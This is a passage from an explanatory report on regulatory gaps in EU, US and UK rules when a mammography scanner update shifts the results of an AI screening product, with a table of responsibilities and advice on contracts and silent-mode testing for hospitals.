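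This duty does not yet apply to medical products. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), often called the Digital Omnibus, amended the AI Act and entered into force on 27 July 2026, as the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) notes. It moved the starting date for AI in medical devices from 2 August 2027 to 2 August 2028, according to Cooley's *Digital AI omnibus delays key deadlines introduces new rules*. The preamble attributes the delay to late technical standards and slow preparation by national authorities. The regulation also lets the European Commission limit AI Act duties where product law already provides equivalent protection.

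The duty may never apply to medical devices in its present form. The Commission has proposed moving them to another section of the act's annex. Products in that section are exempt from the high-risk requirements unless the Commission applies particular ones through a further legal act, according to *EC proposes changes to AI in vitro medical device regulation* by the law firm Simmons & Simmons. On 3 December 2026 the European Parliament's health committee backed removing duplicate requirements and called for rules tailored to AI devices, according to caleaeuropeana.ro's *PE sprijină stimularea inovării și dezvoltarea de noi dispozitive medicale*. The committee also wants to exempt some product updates from repeating the full conformity assessment, which would give hospitals more reason to test new versions themselves. These proposals are not law. In a progress report, the Council of the European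 Union (2026) expected Parliament to vote on its position in early 2027.

Meanwhile, the existing Medical Device Regulation still requires a device intended for use with other equipment to be safe in that combination, and the device's instructions must state any restrictions. The regulation does not explicitly require testing across scanners either, but a hospital can reasonably ask an AI vendor which combinations it tested.

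In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) recommends testing across devices, but its guidance is not binding, even when final. In draft guidance from January 2025 on managing AI devices over their lifecycle, the FDA advises developers to show that their test data represent the patients and equipment the product is meant for. Separate guidance, finalized in December 2024, lets developers submit a plan describing future changes to their model and how they will test them. Once the FDA has authorized the plan, the developer can make those changes without a new application. A developer could use this to add support for another make of scanner. The plan covers only changes to the developer's own product, not a scanner manufacturer's update.

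British law leaves the choice of tests largely to the manufacturer. According to the Royal College of Radiologists, regulations made in 2024 require manufacturers to monitor their devices' performance throughout the devices' lifetime, in proportion to the risk. The Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA) enforces the regulations and collects reports of adverse incidents. In its guidance, the College recommends that hospitals run checks across scanners. A separate rule requires hospitals to list the software that helps staff interpret images made with ionizing radiation. The required entries include the AI product's version but not the version of the scanner's processing software, so the list would not have recorded the change that affected Mia.

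### Who acts when another company's scanner changes

The law and professional guidance leave part of the work unassigned. The division below is based on what each party can know and change.

| Party | What it controls | What it should do |
|---|---|---|
| AI developer | The model and its versions | Publish the machines and software versions it has tested, and test new ones |
| Scanner manufacturer | Image processing and its updates | Warn hospitals before an update that changes how images look |
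| Hospital | The machines, the threshold and the way staff use the model | Monitor each machine and restrict the model when a result lapses |
| Regulator | Access to the market | Set minimum tests and compare incident reports from different hospitals |

A scanner update shows the gap between the first two rows. The manufacturer knows what the update does to the images but may not know which AI products a hospital runs on them. It can show that the new images suit radiologists, their intended readers, without testing any other company's model. The AI developer knows its model but may not learn of the update. Each company can therefore meet its own obligations even if the model fails on the new images. Only the hospital sees both products, and it usually can't inspect the software of either.

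The College's guidance has the same gap. Its questions for AI suppliers include whether they retest performance when new scanners or image-processing updates arrive. It also has questions for the companies whose platforms connect AI products to a hospital's systems, but none for scanner manufacturers.

Even the professional bodies have described the Grampian case inaccurately. The five societies say that a breast-screening product's recall rate changed substantially after an update "of the AI tool". If they mean Mia, as seems likely, they blame the wrong company, because the update was to the mammography machines. The College identifies the right software but writes that the update caused the model to flag nearly 50% of studies. That was the rate at the vendor's original threshold, and most of those images were taken before the update. A hospital relying on the societies' account would complain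 to the AI vendor, and one relying on the College's might not notice that the threshold had been wrong from the start.

Regulators tend to learn of such a failure late. British hospitals are supposed to report any event that caused or nearly caused an injury, or that affected a patient's diagnosis or treatment. A surge in recalls would probably lead to a report, but missed cancers would go unreported until someone connected them with the update, and a single hospital might have only two or three.

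A hospital can close much of the gap through its contracts, by requiring the scanner manufacturer to announce every update to image processing and the AI developer to state whether it has tested its model with the update. If the developer hasn't, the hospital can update one machine first and run the model there in silent mode while radiologists read the images as usual. Comparing a few weeks of scores from that machine with scores from the unchanged ones would reveal a large shift in false alarms before it affected most patients. In Grampian, one machine received the new software in 2016 and the others only in 2019, so a program using Mia at the time could have had years of warning.
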